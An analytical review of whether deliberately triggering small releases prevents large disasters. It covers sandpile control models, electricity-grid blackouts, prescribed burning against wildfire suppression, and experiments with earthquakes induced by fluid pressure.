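In *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013) study what happens when somebody tries to control such a system. Their network has up to a million nodes, each linked at random to three others. Each node has a capacity of two grains. At every step, one new grain lands on a node. A node that receives a third grain *topples*, sending one grain to each of its three neighbours. Any neighbour pushed over capacity also topples, and this continues until no node is over capacity. Each grain that moves has a small chance ε of disappearing, called *dissipation*. The size of a cascade is the number of topplings, so a grain that lands on a node with room for it starts a cascade of size zero.

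The controller chooses only μ, the probability that the new grain lands on a node already at capacity and so starts a cascade. The controller cannot alter the network, the dissipation or the toppling rule. Noël and colleagues compare raising μ to starting fires in fire-prone areas, and lowering it to putting out every fire.

The total amount of toppling is not under the controller's control. In the long run, one grain must leave for each grain that arrives. Each toppling moves three grains, so it removes 3ε of a grain on average, and the average size ⟨s⟩ has to satisfy

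3ε⟨s⟩ = 1.

With 5 percent dissipation, each added grain causes an average of 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7, topplings, counting the grains that start no cascade. The controller can only redistribute those topplings between small and large cascades. If harm were proportional to topplings, changing μ would not reduce it, just as changing the interval doesn't help when harm is proportional to load.

Cascades average 6.7 topplings when 99 percent of grains start one, and 133 when only 5 percent do. The largest cascades differ even more, because in the model's equations cascades become rapidly rarer beyond about 23 topplings in the first case and about 8,000 in the second. When the controller avoids cascades, sand accumulates until most full nodes have full neighbours. This moves the system closer to the critical point, at which each toppling after the first in a cascade sets off an average of one more.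 That average is about 0.79 in the first case and about 0.99 in the second.

### What the cascades cost

To judge which policy is better, Noël and colleagues assign a loss to each cascade size. They use two functions, both of which include a benefit of 1 when a grain starts no cascade, since infrastructure and investments usually earn something on uneventful days. In the first function, each toppling adds a loss of 0.07 up to 10,000 topplings and 0.5 after that. In the second, the loss is 0.005 times the size raised to the power 1.5. Noël and colleagues call these functions concave, but when a cascade occurs they are convex in the usual sense, because each further toppling adds at least as much loss as the one before.

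The table gives approximate average costs per added grain, worked out from the model's equations. A negative cost is a net benefit.

| Share of grains that start a cascade | Average size of those cascades | Cost with a tipping point at 10,000 | Cost with size to the power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.7 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 133 | −0.37 | 0.8 |

The policies rank in opposite orders under the two functions. With the tipping point, cascades of more than 10,000 topplings are rare enough, even at 5 percent, that the benefit of the uneventful days outweighs their harm. With the power function, cascades of a few thousand topplings already do a lot of harm, and avoiding small ones doesn't make up for it. Both functions are convex above zero, so knowing that harm is convex is not enough to choose between frequent and infrequent triggering.

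Under both functions, the average loss is lowest somewhere between the two extremes. For the power function, it is roughly μ − 1 + 0.08/μ, where μ is the fraction of grains that start a cascade, and it is lowest when that fraction is about 30 percent. Apart from the constant, the formula has the same form as 1/T + 0.01T, with μ in place of 1/T. The lost benefit of a quiet day corresponds to the fixed loss from a release.

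In a supplement, Noël and colleagues assume that cascade sizes follow an exact power law with an exponential cutoff, and they find that the optimum μ is 0.375 and 0.241 for two other sets of cost parameters. At these values, most grains still land without starting a cascade. The optimum rises as large cascades become more damaging, and it rises faster when dissipation is low. But μ can't exceed 1, so if dissipation is very low and large cascades are very damaging, even constant triggering leaves considerable harm.

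In *Controlling Cost in Sandpile Models Through Local Adjustment of Drive*, Parsaeifard and Moghimi-Araghi (2019) object to the benefit for quiet days because a very small earthquake is hardly different from no earthquake. They drop the benefit and keep a cost that rises as size to the power 1.5. In their simulations, triggering as often as possible then always gives the lowest total cost, as one would expect when harm is convex and there is no fixed cost. When they add a cost for searching for sites that are ready to topple, the optimum is again intermediate. With the costs they chose, it is best to search about 58 percent of the time.

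The objection seems right for earthquakes but less so for a power company or a mountain highway, which do lose money even when an interruption is small. The optimum depends on every release having some cost regardless of its size, and the cost of finding the right place to trigger a release would also meet that condition.

### Knowing where to trigger

Noël and colleagues do not specify how the controller finds nodes at capacity. They note that these nodes are hard to find when rare and hard to avoid when common, so pushing μ all the way to 1 or 0 could take unlimited effort. Other researchers have simulated controllers with more realistic information.

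In Parsaeifard and Moghimi-Araghi's model, a controller compares only nine sites on a square grid, a randomly chosen one and its eight neighbours, and adds a grain to the fullest or the emptiest. Always choosing the fullest triggers small releases and lowers the harm from cascades by at most a third. Always choosing the emptiest avoids small releases but raises the harm up to fourfold. On a grid of about 65,000 sites, it also increases the largest cascades from about 10,000 topplings to about a million, so that each site topples more than ten times on average.

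In *Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models*, Cajueiro and Andrade (2010) use a more ambitious scheme that simulates avalanches before they happen. They protect one region of a larger grid on which sand moves only downhill. Whenever the next grain is likely enough to fall in or near the region, the controller uses a copy of the region to simulate a grain landing on each site. If the resulting avalanche would reach a target size, the controller empties that site early. A target of 4 topplings requires 0.32 interventions per time step, and a target of 8 requires 0.12. Both targets make large avalanches much rarer, reducing their absolute number and not just their share of a larger total.

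In *Controlling self-organized criticality in complex networks*, Cajueiro and Andrade (2010) use a rule of thumb to avoid the heavy computation of simulating every possible avalanche. They trigger the nodes with the most links whenever those nodes are one grain short of toppling. They test this on two kinds of artificial network and on a map of the western United States power grid with 4,941 nodes, although their model moves sand, not electricity, along the lines. Triggering the best-connected 5 percent of nodes strongly reduces large cascades. Controlling that percentage takes about three times as many interventions in a network with more evenly spread links as in one with a few very well-connected hubs.

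In both studies, triggering at random places with the same frequency helps much less. This matters when applying the renewal calculation to a real slope or forest, because the calculation assumes that each planned release discharges the load. An explosive charge set off where a slope is under little stress uses money and patrol time but leaves the dangerous part unchanged. Cajueiro and Andrade say their method may not suit snow avalanches, which can grow as they move. In their model, an avalanche dies out unless it keeps reaching sites that already hold sand.

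### Removing the load without a release

A controller who can remove sand is no longer bound by the balance that fixes the average size of cascades. In *Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model* (de Jongh, Járai and colleagues, 2026), the controller may remove one grain before each new grain arrives, and each removal counts as β topplings. This is like carting brush out of a forest instead of burning it. Because cascades no longer have to dissipate the removed grains, intervention can be worthwhile even though harm in this model is proportional to the number of topplings.

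For several simple networks, it has been proved exactly when intervening is worthwhile. If every site is linked to every other and to an exit, each added grain causes one toppling on average. The best policy is then to remove a grain every time if removal costs less than one toppling, and never to intervene if it costs more.

On a line of sites with exits at the two ends, the answer is more gradual. Sand in the middle has furthest to travel, so it causes the most topplings on its way out. For a line of nine sites, the results are:

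| Cost of removing a grain | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Remove the leftmost grain whenever there is one |
| 1 to 3 | Remove grains only from the middle seven sites |
| 3 to 6 | Only from the middle five |
| 6 to 10 | Only from the middle three |
| 10 to 12.5 | Only from the centre |
| Above 12.5 | Never intervene |

The threshold for never intervening grows roughly with the square of the line's length, so removal is worth more in a larger system. An earlier paper, *Optimal local interventions in the two-dimensional Abelian sandpile model*, by de Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2026), considers only how removal affects the next avalanche. In a square block of full sites, the best places to remove sand balance shrinking the largest avalanches against shrinking a greater number of avalanches by less.

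Neither paper covers convex harm. de Jongh and colleagues list it as future work and expect that it may favour policies that put more weight on preventing catastrophes. They also say that the sandpile shares only broad qualitative features with real avalanches, so the thresholds are not estimates for any actual slope.

### Do small blackouts prevent large ones?

The best-developed attempt to apply these ideas to a real system is the work on electricity grids. When a transmission line fails, its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload and fail too. In August 2003, such a cascade cut off power to 50 million people in North America.

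Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, argue that power grids drift over the years towards a critical point, where failures begin to spread widely. Demand grows by about 2 percent a year, which uses up spare capacity. When a blackout occurs, engineers strengthen the lines involved. A grid with plenty of spare capacity has few blackouts, so engineers upgrade it less and the surplus shrinks. Blackouts then become more frequent and lead to more upgrades. These opposing pressures hold the grid near the critical point.

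Dobson and colleagues tested this in a computer model of a standard test grid with 118 connection points. In one experiment, they kept overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded, to represent operators getting better at handling minor problems. Small outages became rarer, but large ones became more frequent once the grid had settled into its new long-run state.

In this model, strain on the grid builds up relative to its capacity, and a small blackout relieves it mainly by prompting an upgrade. The benefit therefore doesn't require deliberate blackouts. A company that strengthened its lines after near misses could have fewer small blackouts without making a large one more likely. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) supports this with a different model, in which several kinds of proactive maintenance suppress large blackouts. It also points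 out that engineers can alter the components of a grid, unlike the earth's crust.

The experiment counts outages of different sizes but doesn't add up their harm, so it doesn't settle whether preventing small blackouts is a mistake overall. That depends on how fast harm grows with blackout size. Dobson and colleagues assume that cost is roughly proportional to size, but they think large blackouts may well cost more than that, especially when indirect costs are included. Even if cost is proportional to size, large blackouts could account for at least as much of the total risk as small ones, because the frequency of blackouts falls so slowly as size increases.

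Evidence from real grids is much weaker than evidence from the models. The sizes of North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 roughly follow a power law, as one would expect near a critical point, and records from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China show similar patterns. But the records are short, and a power law alone doesn't show that a grid organised itself into that state. For North American line failures, which are related to blackouts but not the same thing, other heavy-tailed distributions also fit reasonably well.

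*For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010), a review of smart-grid technology, quotes an analysis by Hines and colleagues which found that large US blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. This could be because the grid keeps returning to the same strained state, or because the prevention was not very effective. According to the review, little is known about how changes such as managing customers' demand would affect the distribution of blackout sizes.

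Researchers still disagree about how closely real grids follow the model. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* presents its simulations and blackout data as further evidence that a growing grid organises itself towards criticality. But Dobson and colleagues say it is an open question how close real grids are to the long-run balance, and they assume grids are near it because this is the simplest assumption. If a grid is far from that balance, or takes many decades to reach it, preventing small blackouts could bring benefits for a long time before any increase in large ones.

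## Prescribed burning in forests

A prescribed burn is a fire that land managers light in chosen weather to consume dead wood, brush and litter before a wildfire can. This fuel is the load, every fire is a release, and a prescribed burn is a triggered release. Forest fuel builds up over years or decades, whereas snow builds up over days or weeks. An escaped burn can spread for weeks, while an avalanche stops at the bottom of the slope.

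Many conifer forests in the western United States evolved with frequent, mostly mild fires that cleared the ground and left the large trees alive. When crews put those fires out, the fuel stays. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) estimates that dead branches of medium thickness build up by 0.036 tonnes per hectare a year. Over a century, that adds about a third to the 11 tonnes per hectare it uses as an average. Foresters call this the fire suppression paradox, because putting out a fire today makes later fires harder to put out.

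### Which fires get past the crews

Suppression also changes the mix of fires, even if no extra fuel builds up. Crews can easily put out a low fire in forest litter on a calm day, but they can do little about a fire spreading through treetops in high wind, so the fires that keep burning are mostly extreme. Kreider and colleagues call this the *suppression bias*. In the United States, crews contain 97 to 99 percent of fires before they reach 300 acres, and 1 percent of fires account for 98 percent of the area burned.

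Field data can't easily isolate this effect, because people fight fires almost everywhere, so Kreider and colleagues simulated it. Each fire in their model starts on a random day in a 150-day season and spreads as an ellipse, at a speed that depends on the day's wind and fuel moisture. They ran every ignition five times with the same weather, fuel and terrain, changing only the response:

- In one run, nobody fights the fire.
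- In three runs, crews arrive after four hours, two hours or one hour and suppress mild fire more heavily than intense fire. Kreider and colleagues call this "regressive" suppression, after taxes that take a larger share of low incomes.
- In a "progressive" run, crews skip the initial attack and later suppress the more intense fire most heavily, up to the point where it becomes too intense to fight.

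They repeated this across 25 levels of fuel dryness and 25 fuel loads, each covering 240 years of modelled change. That came to 5 million simulated fires for each of the two ranges.

The fastest attack more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity, compared with no suppression. It raised average severity by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3, as much as 102 years of either climate drying or fuel build-up would add in the model. Progressive suppression lowered the high-severity share by 15 to 17 percent.

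In the model, a suppressed fire burns no more ground than the same fire left alone, and suppression reduces the total area burned. Average severity rises largely because suppression removes mild fires from the average, so these results do not show that suppression increases total harm. This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which nine small disasters lowered the average harm but raised the total.

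In the model, burned area grows faster with suppression as fuels dry out, but from a much lower level. It grows by 5.0 percent a year under the fastest attack and by 1.8 percent a year with no suppression. If suppression initially held burned area to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, then after 50 years at those rates it would still be less than half of the unsuppressed figure. But it would have grown more than elevenfold, instead of about 2.4 times, and people would have had to adapt much faster.

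The case against suppression therefore depends mainly on how the mild fires it prevents would have affected later ones. The simulation leaves this out because its fires don't change the fuel available to later ones. Kreider and colleagues reasonably say this makes their estimate of suppression's effect on severity conservative. We need evidence from real forests to learn whether mild fires reduce later harm.

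### What mild fire does to the next fire

The largest recent study is *The air pollution benefits of low-severity fire* (Higuera-Mendieta and Burke, 2026), which uses two decades of satellite data from California. Prescribed burning has been too rare there to study on a large scale, so Higuera-Mendieta and Burke used land that had burned mildly in a wildfire as a stand-in, and estimated what would have happened there without the mild fire. After a mild fire, very severe wildfire was 92 percent less likely on the same land. Some reduction lasted for a decade and extended 5 kilometres from the burned area.

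The 92 percent figure is for conifer forest immediately after the mild fire. In shrubland, which covers much of southern California, the protection faded within four years, and mild fire did not clearly reduce the risk of very severe fire, according to Stanford's *Prescribed burns could cut California wildfire smoke by 10%*.

The study also found a 53 percent reduction in wildfire in conifer forests, but published accounts disagree about which fires this covers. *Why setting forest fires on purpose prevents extreme blazes*, a June 2026 Washington Post story carried by The Spokesman-Review, applies the figure to severe wildfires. National Forest Advocates, a campaign group, applies it to all wildfires in the first year. If the campaign group is right, mild fire makes later fires rarer as well as less severe.

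Mild wildfires are an imperfect proxy for prescribed burns. Ground may burn mildly because it is damp or has little fuel, which would also protect it from the next fire. Comparing it with similar ground removes only the differences that researchers can measure. *Low-intensity fires mitigate the risk of high-intensity wildfires in California's forests* (Wu, Sverdrup and colleagues) also found a substantial reduction in later high-intensity fire, but it too relied on low-intensity fires seen by satellite, so it has a similar weakness.

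Kelp, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Recent Prescribed Burning and Land Management on Wildfire Burn Severity*, studied 186 places in the western United States that managers had treated between autumn 2018 and spring 2020 and that wildfires then burned in 2020. Because the records gave only a point and an acreage for each treatment, they drew a circle of that acreage around the point and compared it with a ring of equal area just outside. Burn severity, measured by satellite from the change in vegetation, was 16 percent lower inside the circles (95 percent confidence interval: about 8 to 24 percent).

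That average includes 60 sites where crews only thinned the trees and 11 with other treatments, mostly chemical. The reduction was 27 percent for burning alone and 8 percent for thinning, though the 8 percent could be due to chance. The circles also make the comparison less accurate, because they rarely match the shape of a real burn. Where Kelp and colleagues had exact boundaries for treatments in California, the reduction was 36 percent, although those sites may differ from the rest in other ways.

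The 92 and 16 percent figures measure different things. Kelp and colleagues measured average severity only in places that a wildfire reached. Higuera-Mendieta and Burke measured the chance of very severe fire, which also falls if the wildfire never arrives. A modest drop in average severity can also eliminate many very severe fires.

Treatments seem to work less well near houses, where people most want them. Kelp and colleagues found a reduction of 8.5 percent there, which could be due to chance, compared with 20 percent elsewhere. Crews near houses mostly thin instead of burning, and Kelp and colleagues suggest that crews who do burn there may be too cautious to remove much fuel.

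### How often treated ground meets a wildfire

A prescribed burn can reduce the severity of a later wildfire on the treated ground only if a wildfire reaches that ground. *Encountering Prescribed Fire* (Beidler, Baker and colleagues, 2024) compared maps of 68,684 burns on US Forest Service land from 2003 to 2022 with maps of later wildfires. Wildfire reached 3.7 percent of the treated area within five years, 7.7 percent within ten, and 14.4 percent within 15. Leaving out piles of cut wood burned by crews lowers the ten-year figure to 7.3 percent. *Beyond fuel treatment effectiveness* (Barnett, Parks and colleagues, 2016) found that a later fire reached 6.8 percent of treatments of all kinds on federal land.

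Individual forests differ widely from these national averages. In two western forests, Coronado and Mendocino, wildfire reached more than 80 percent of the treated area within 15 years. In the Northeast and Midwest, wildfire never reached the sites of most burns. The chance that a wildfire reaches a treated site rises over time, but fuel also grows back, so a burn does less to moderate a wildfire in the twelfth year than in the second.

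### Smoke now against smoke later

Smoke shows how much depends on the encounter rate, because every burn produces some. Suppose a burn emits a fraction s of the smoke that a wildfire would produce on the same ground, and cuts the smoke from a later wildfire by a fraction b. If a fraction a of the treated ground later burns, each acre adds s and saves ab on average. Burning therefore reduces total smoke only if

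a > s/b.

Kelp and colleagues estimate that a prescribed burn produces 17 percent as much smoke as a wildfire on the same ground, and cuts the smoke from a later wildfire there by 34 percent. Burning therefore reduces total smoke only if wildfire reaches more than half of the treated ground. They assume that it reaches 75 percent within eight years, and calculate a net reduction in smoke of 14 percent. But they counted any wildfire emissions within 5 kilometres of a burn as an encounter, even if the fire never crossed the treated ground. With an encounter rate of 7 percent, the same formula gives about three times as much smoke with burning as without it.

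*Prescribed fire is unlikely to reduce net PM2.5 emissions in most locations* (Kreider, Urbanski and Fargione, 2026) reaches a similar result for 73 sites from earlier studies. PM2.5 is particles fine enough to get deep into the lungs. When wildfires were assumed to reach treated areas at realistic rates, prescribed burning increased emissions at 99 percent of the sites, and the median increase over ten years was 210 percent. Each tonne of smoke from a prescribed burn prevented only 0.06 tonnes from wildfires.

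Higuera-Mendieta and Burke reach the opposite conclusion for California. They simulated burning 500,000 acres of conifer forest a year from 2010 onward. According to Stanford, smoke rose by about 50 percent in the early years, when wildfires happened to be few. By the fourth year, cumulative smoke was lower than it would have been without the burning, and over the decade it was about 10 percent lower. For each acre treated, the benefits from cleaner air were about five times the harm from the added smoke.

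Part of the disagreement comes from geography, since California's conifer forests burn far more often than the average American forest. Another part comes from protection of neighbouring land. ScienceBlog's *Setting California's Forests on Fire Could Cut Wildfire Smoke by a Tenth* reports that fire risk fell by about 43 percent on unburned land within 2 kilometres of treated areas. The land within 2 kilometres of a point covers about 3,100 acres, more than 50 times the average treatment in Kelp and colleagues' sample. If the 43 percent figure holds for burns that small, most of the benefit is on untreated land, and a calculation limited to treated land leaves it out. Much of that benefit disappears if nearby land burned less for some other reason, such as damper soil.

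The result also depends on the years simulated. The largest savings came in 2020 and 2021, California's worst smoke years on record, so a decade without such years would have shown a smaller gain or none.

Prescribed burning could still improve health even if it increases total emissions, because crews can burn on days when the wind carries smoke away from towns and can warn residents in advance. None of these studies measures the effect on health directly. Burning also has benefits that don't depend on a later wildfire. The fire-science network NRFSN (2026) lists greater biodiversity and better resistance to drought and disease among them.

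### When a burn escapes

A prescribed burn escapes when it spreads beyond the planned area and the crew on site cannot control it. In a 2022 review, the Forest Service put its escape rate at about 0.16 percent, or about seven of its roughly 4,500 burns a year (cited in Li, Baijnath-Rodino and colleagues, 2025, *Temporal and spatial pattern analysis of escaped prescribed fires in California*).

The escape rate for all burns is much less certain. Li and colleagues gathered records of 4,679 prescribed fires and 310 escapes in California from 1991 to 2020. Dividing escapes by fires gives 6.6 percent, about 40 times the Forest Service figure, but they warn against this calculation because the two counts come from different sources. A farmer's burn usually enters the records only if it escapes, which makes the rate look too high. Some escapes are also missing from the records. The researchers found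 one, near Victorville in 2015, on a wildfire news site after it appeared in neither of the state's databases.

Escapes were most frequent in May, June, September and November, near the beginning and end of the wildfire season. Wind speed was the most important environmental factor. Under similar conditions, places with more prescribed burning had fewer escapes. This could be because crews there have more practice or because earlier burns left less fuel, but managers may also burn more often where it is safer.

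The worst recent case involved two Forest Service burns that escaped in New Mexico in 2022. A January burn at Calf Canyon reignited and escaped in April. The second burn escaped on 6 April and became the Hermits Peak fire, and the two fires merged on 22 April. Together they burned about 340,000 acres and cost roughly $100 million to fight. At almost the same time, another burn about 300 kilometres to the south escaped and covered 1,900 acres before crews controlled it.

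In May 2022 the Forest Service suspended all its prescribed burning for a 90-day review. Li and colleagues warn that such suspensions add to the backlog of untreated forest and make later burns harder to approve. An escaped burn that leads to a suspension can therefore increase the danger in forests far from the fire.

### Whether the exchange pays

Suppose that wildfire reaches 7 percent of treated ground within ten years and that treatment reduces losses there by 16 percent. The 16 percent figure is an assumption, because Kelp and colleagues measured damage to vegetation, not losses to people. Before counting smoke and direct costs, the expected saving is 0.07 × 0.16, or 1.12 percent of the losses a wildfire would cause on the treated ground.

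If the average escape did only as much harm as a wildfire on the same ground, burning would need to cut losses by only about 2 percent to break even, since an escape rate of 0.16 percent is small compared with 7 percent. But escapes can be much larger than the planned burn. Burning reduces expected losses as long as the average escape does less than seven times (1.12 ÷ 0.16) as much harm as a wildfire would on the treated ground.

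This limit is stricter than seven whole wildfires because the benefit applies only to the treated part of a wildfire. The burns in Beidler and colleagues' data average about 280 acres, so if every burned acre does equal harm, the average escape must stay below about 1,960 acres. The smaller New Mexico escape would just about meet that limit, while the merged fire was more than 170 times the limit.

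How much such a fire matters depends on how often one happens. The 4,500 burns in a year, at 280 acres each, treat about 1.26 million acres. Wildfire reaches about 88,000 of those acres within ten years, and reducing losses there by 16 percent prevents as much harm as keeping wildfire off about 14,000 acres. A single escape of 340,000 acres therefore cancels the benefit of 24 years of burning, even if no other escape does any harm.

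The result depends heavily on the encounter rate and the effect of the burn. The table also gives results for a forest where half the treated ground meets a wildfire, and for the 27 percent reduction that Kelp and colleagues found from burning alone.

| Treated ground that meets a wildfire | Cut in losses there | Break-even cost of an average escape, as a multiple of the wildfire loss on the treated ground | Years of burning needed to offset a 340,000-acre escape |
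|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 16% | 7 | 24 |
| 7% | 27% | 12 | 14 |
| 50% | 16% | 50 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 27% | 84 | 2 |

With one escape of this size per decade, burning would be a net loss in the first two rows and a clear net benefit in the last two. The escape rate matters just as much. The Spokesman-Review reports that about 99 percent of burns stay contained. If the other 1 percent all escaped, the break-even multiple in the first row would fall from 7 to about 1.1.

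Several assumptions favour burning. The 16 percent reduction comes from wildfires that arrived within about two years, so it is probably too high for a whole decade. An escape that starts in windy weather may also do more harm per acre than the average wildfire. Other assumptions work against burning. The calculation leaves out the protection of neighbouring land and how treated areas make firefighting easier. It also counts every acre of an escape as additional harm, although some of that land would have burned later anyway. Protection of neighbouring land could outweigh all the other factors if it is as strong as Higuera-Mendieta and Burke estimate.

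Direct costs make burning even harder to justify. Stanford estimates that treatment in California costs roughly $170 an acre. At that price, burning pays for itself only if a wildfire does more than about $15,000 of harm per acre in the first row, or about $1,300 in the last. This is a strong reason to choose locations carefully, because a burn costs much the same whether or not a wildfire ever reaches the site.

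The same method gives a rough estimate of the benefit lost to the 90-day suspension of burning in 2022. If burns were spread evenly over the year, the suspension would have lost a benefit equal to avoiding about 3,500 acres of wildfire in the first row and 42,000 in the last. Both areas are much smaller than the fire that led to the suspension. The loss would be larger if the suspension made officials reluctant to approve burns for years afterwards.

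### The American dispute over full suppression

In April 2026, US Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins, whose department includes the Forest Service, wrote that it would "continue our full suppression strategy" to protect forests and rural communities. The Put Out the Fire Act, introduced by Representative Tom McClintock in 2025, would require federal agencies to extinguish fires within 24 hours of detecting them. National Forest Advocates reports that the bill passed the House Natural Resources Committee in July 2025.

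Rollins also wants more prescribed burning and mechanical thinning "where conditions allow". The two sides disagree mainly about managed wildfire, the practice of letting some naturally started fires keep burning for their benefits. The US Wildland Fire Service, a new agency in the Interior Department, told The Washington Post that its approach would prevent future megafires "without the added risk to our communities that 'beneficial fire' represents".

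The crew on a prescribed burn chooses the day and prepares the boundaries, but a lightning fire can start at any time and may burn for weeks, through whatever weather comes. In July 2025, lightning started the Dragon Bravo fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon. The National Park Service at first tried to confine the fire instead of putting it out. About a week later, strong winds drove it out of control, and it destroyed the historic Grand Canyon Lodge.

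Critics reply that suppression leaves fuel for worse fires and that deliberate thinning and burning cannot keep up. Lenya Quinn-Davidson, who directs the University of California's fire network and co-wrote Li and colleagues' study, told the Post that it's impossible to thin or burn every acre that needs it. Steve Ellis, a former deputy director of the Bureau of Land Management, said that "we will not suppress our way to success" and wants to keep every tool available.

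The figures support Quinn-Davidson's point about scale. California aimed to burn 400,000 acres a year by 2025 but burned 63,551 acres from 2024 to 2025. Even if it burned that much every year, treating the state's 20 million acres of conifer forest once would take more than 300 years. The Spokesman-Review also reports that Forest Service burning fell from 2.1 million acres in 2024 to 1.1 million in 2025, although National Forest Advocates gives the same figures for all hazardous fuel treatment, not just burning. The agency had treated nearly 2 million acres in 2026 by June, and it says its reorganisation has not weakened its commitment to burning.

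Higuera-Mendieta and Burke measured the benefits of wildfire on ground that turned out to burn mildly. Managers have to decide whether to let a fire burn before they know how severe it will be, so any estimate of the value of letting fires burn must also count the ones that turn severe. The study therefore supports managed wildfire less directly than Víctor Resco de Dios, a forestry researcher, concludes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study assesses benefits of prescribed forest fires for air pollution*.

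In a forest like the one in the last row of the table, a managed fire that burned 10,000 acres mildly would prevent as much harm as stopping 1,350 acres of wildfire. If the fire could instead grow to 340,000 acres, the gamble breaks even when the chance of that is about 0.4 percent, or 1 in 250. A remote fire shortly before the autumn rains might be worth the risk, while one upwind of a town in July probably would not. Kreider and colleagues likewise recommend aggressive suppression near buildings and a lighter response where feasible.

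A nationwide 24-hour rule would mainly affect the fires that managers now choose to let burn, because it would remove that choice. It would change little for the great majority of fires, which crews already stop while they are small, and it would not make extreme fires any easier to put out.

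## Earthquakes, volcanoes and gas-filled lakes

Forest managers can inspect the fuel they plan to burn and wait for suitable weather. Strain on a fault, gas in magma and gas at the bottom of a lake are all out of sight, and a release may be impossible to stop once it begins. Engineers have clearly reduced only the danger from gas in lakes.

### A million small earthquakes

The two sides of the San Andreas Fault in California move past each other by a few centimetres a year. Where friction holds them in place, strain can build up for hundreds of years until one great earthquake releases it. An old idea is to set off many small earthquakes so that too little strain remains for a great one.

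Macmillan's textbook page *Can Earthquakes Be Controlled?* calculates how many magnitude 4 earthquakes it would take to match one magnitude 8. A magnitude 8 earthquake typically moves about 10,000 square kilometres of fault by an average of 5 metres, while a magnitude 4 moves about 1 square kilometre by 5 centimetres. The area differs by a factor of 10,000 and the slip by a factor of 100, so one magnitude 8 equals a million magnitude 4s. Each step of one magnitude multiplies the area by 10 and the slip by about 3.2, which is why the energy rises about 32-fold.

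The table applies this to a fault that has one magnitude 8 earthquake a century.

| Magnitude of the triggered earthquakes | Number equal to one magnitude 8 | Rate needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32 | One every three years |
| 6 | 1,000 | 10 a year |
| 5 | 32,000 | 320 a year |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 a year |

Replacing one great earthquake with many small ones looks attractive because harm rises disproportionately with size. A magnitude 4 rarely does much damage, while a magnitude 8 can destroy a city. If the great earthquake would cost $200 billion (an invented figure), replacing it with a million small ones would break even if each cost $200,000.

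Small earthquakes are naturally far too few to release as much energy as a large one. In *Earthquake Facts & Earthquake Fantasy*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains that earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each step down in magnitude, so a single magnitude 6 is matched by only about ten magnitude 5s, a hundred magnitude 4s and a thousand magnitude 3s. Matching the energy of the magnitude 6 would take 32 of magnitude 5, 1,000 of magnitude 4 or 32,000 of magnitude 3. At the natural ratios, all the smaller earthquakes together release less than half as much energy as the magnitude 6. Fewer replacements would be needed if they were larger, but ten magnitude 6 earthquakes a year would themselves be a disaster.

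Macmillan estimates that drilling thousands of holes and pumping water down them would cost billions of dollars, and calls this prohibitive. A great earthquake under a city could cost far more, so expense alone may not rule out the idea.

The more serious problem is that any of the small earthquakes might grow into a large one. USGS's *Can we use explosives to cause small earthquakes* points out that small and large earthquakes start in exactly the same way, so nobody could choose the size. If the natural ratios extend to magnitude 8, there is about one earthquake of that size for every 10,000 of magnitude 4. If triggered earthquakes grew that often, a programme that triggered 10,000 a year would set off a magnitude 8 earthquake in about a year, on average.

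The ratio on a single fault may be quite different, but the calculation shows how safe each small earthquake would have to be. The fault already has roughly a 1 percent chance of a great earthquake each year. For the 10,000 small earthquakes to add less than another 1 percent in total, each must have less than a one in a million chance of growing into a great one. Triggering 10,000 a year would only release new strain as it builds up. To also release a century of stored strain within ten years, crews would have to trigger another 100,000 a year on a fault that was ready to break.

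### What fluid pressure can control

In 1962 engineers at the Rocky Mountain Arsenal, a US Army chemical-weapons plant near Denver, began pumping wastewater deep underground, and small earthquakes started in an area that had been quiet. The Army stopped in 1966, and over the following years the earthquakes almost ceased. *An experiment in earthquake control at Rangely, Colorado* (Raleigh, Healy and Bredehoeft, 1976) tested whether fluid pressure was the cause by raising and lowering the pressure in part of an oil field where the operator was already injecting water to force out oil.

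A normal stress σ presses the two sides of a fault together, while a shear stress τ pushes them past each other. Water in the fault at pressure P carries part of the normal stress, so friction can resist a shear stress of only μ(σ − P), where μ is the coefficient of friction. The fault slips once the water pressure exceeds

P = σ − τ/μ.

Raleigh and colleagues measured the stresses in a borehole and the friction on rock samples, and predicted that earthquakes would start at about 257 bars. They then recorded the following near their four wells.

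| Period | Fluid pressure | Earthquakes within 1 km of the wells |
|---|---|---|
| October 1969 to November 1970, injecting | Rising from 235 to 275 bars | 28 a month |
| November 1970 to May 1971, pumping out | Falling to 203 bars | About 1 a month |
| From May 1971, injecting again | Up to 265 bars | Fewer than 1 a month |
| October 1972 to January 1973, injecting | Rising from 257 to 275 bars | 6 a month |
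| January to April 1973, injecting | About 280 bars | 26 a month |
| From May 1973, pumping out | Falling | None |

The prediction was only roughly right, since a pressure of 265 bars in 1971 produced hardly any earthquakes. But in May 1973 the earthquakes near the wells stopped within a day of the crew starting to pump water out, which is hard to explain unless the water pressure had been causing them.

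The Rangely experiment showed that people can turn small earthquakes on and off, but not that small earthquakes prevent large ones. The site posed little risk of a large earthquake. Oil extraction just north of the wells kept the pressure low along most of the fault, so only a short stretch could slip, and the largest earthquake reached magnitude 3.1. The fault was so small that, according to Raleigh and colleagues, nobody would have found it outside an oil field.

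They nevertheless sketched a scheme for the San Andreas, with wells 5 kilometres apart and about 5 kilometres deep. Crews would pump water out of two neighbouring wells to strengthen the fault there, then inject water midway between them. This would set off an earthquake of about magnitude 4.5, which would stop at the strengthened patches. Six months later the crews would swap the wells' roles and release the strain that had built up at the patches.

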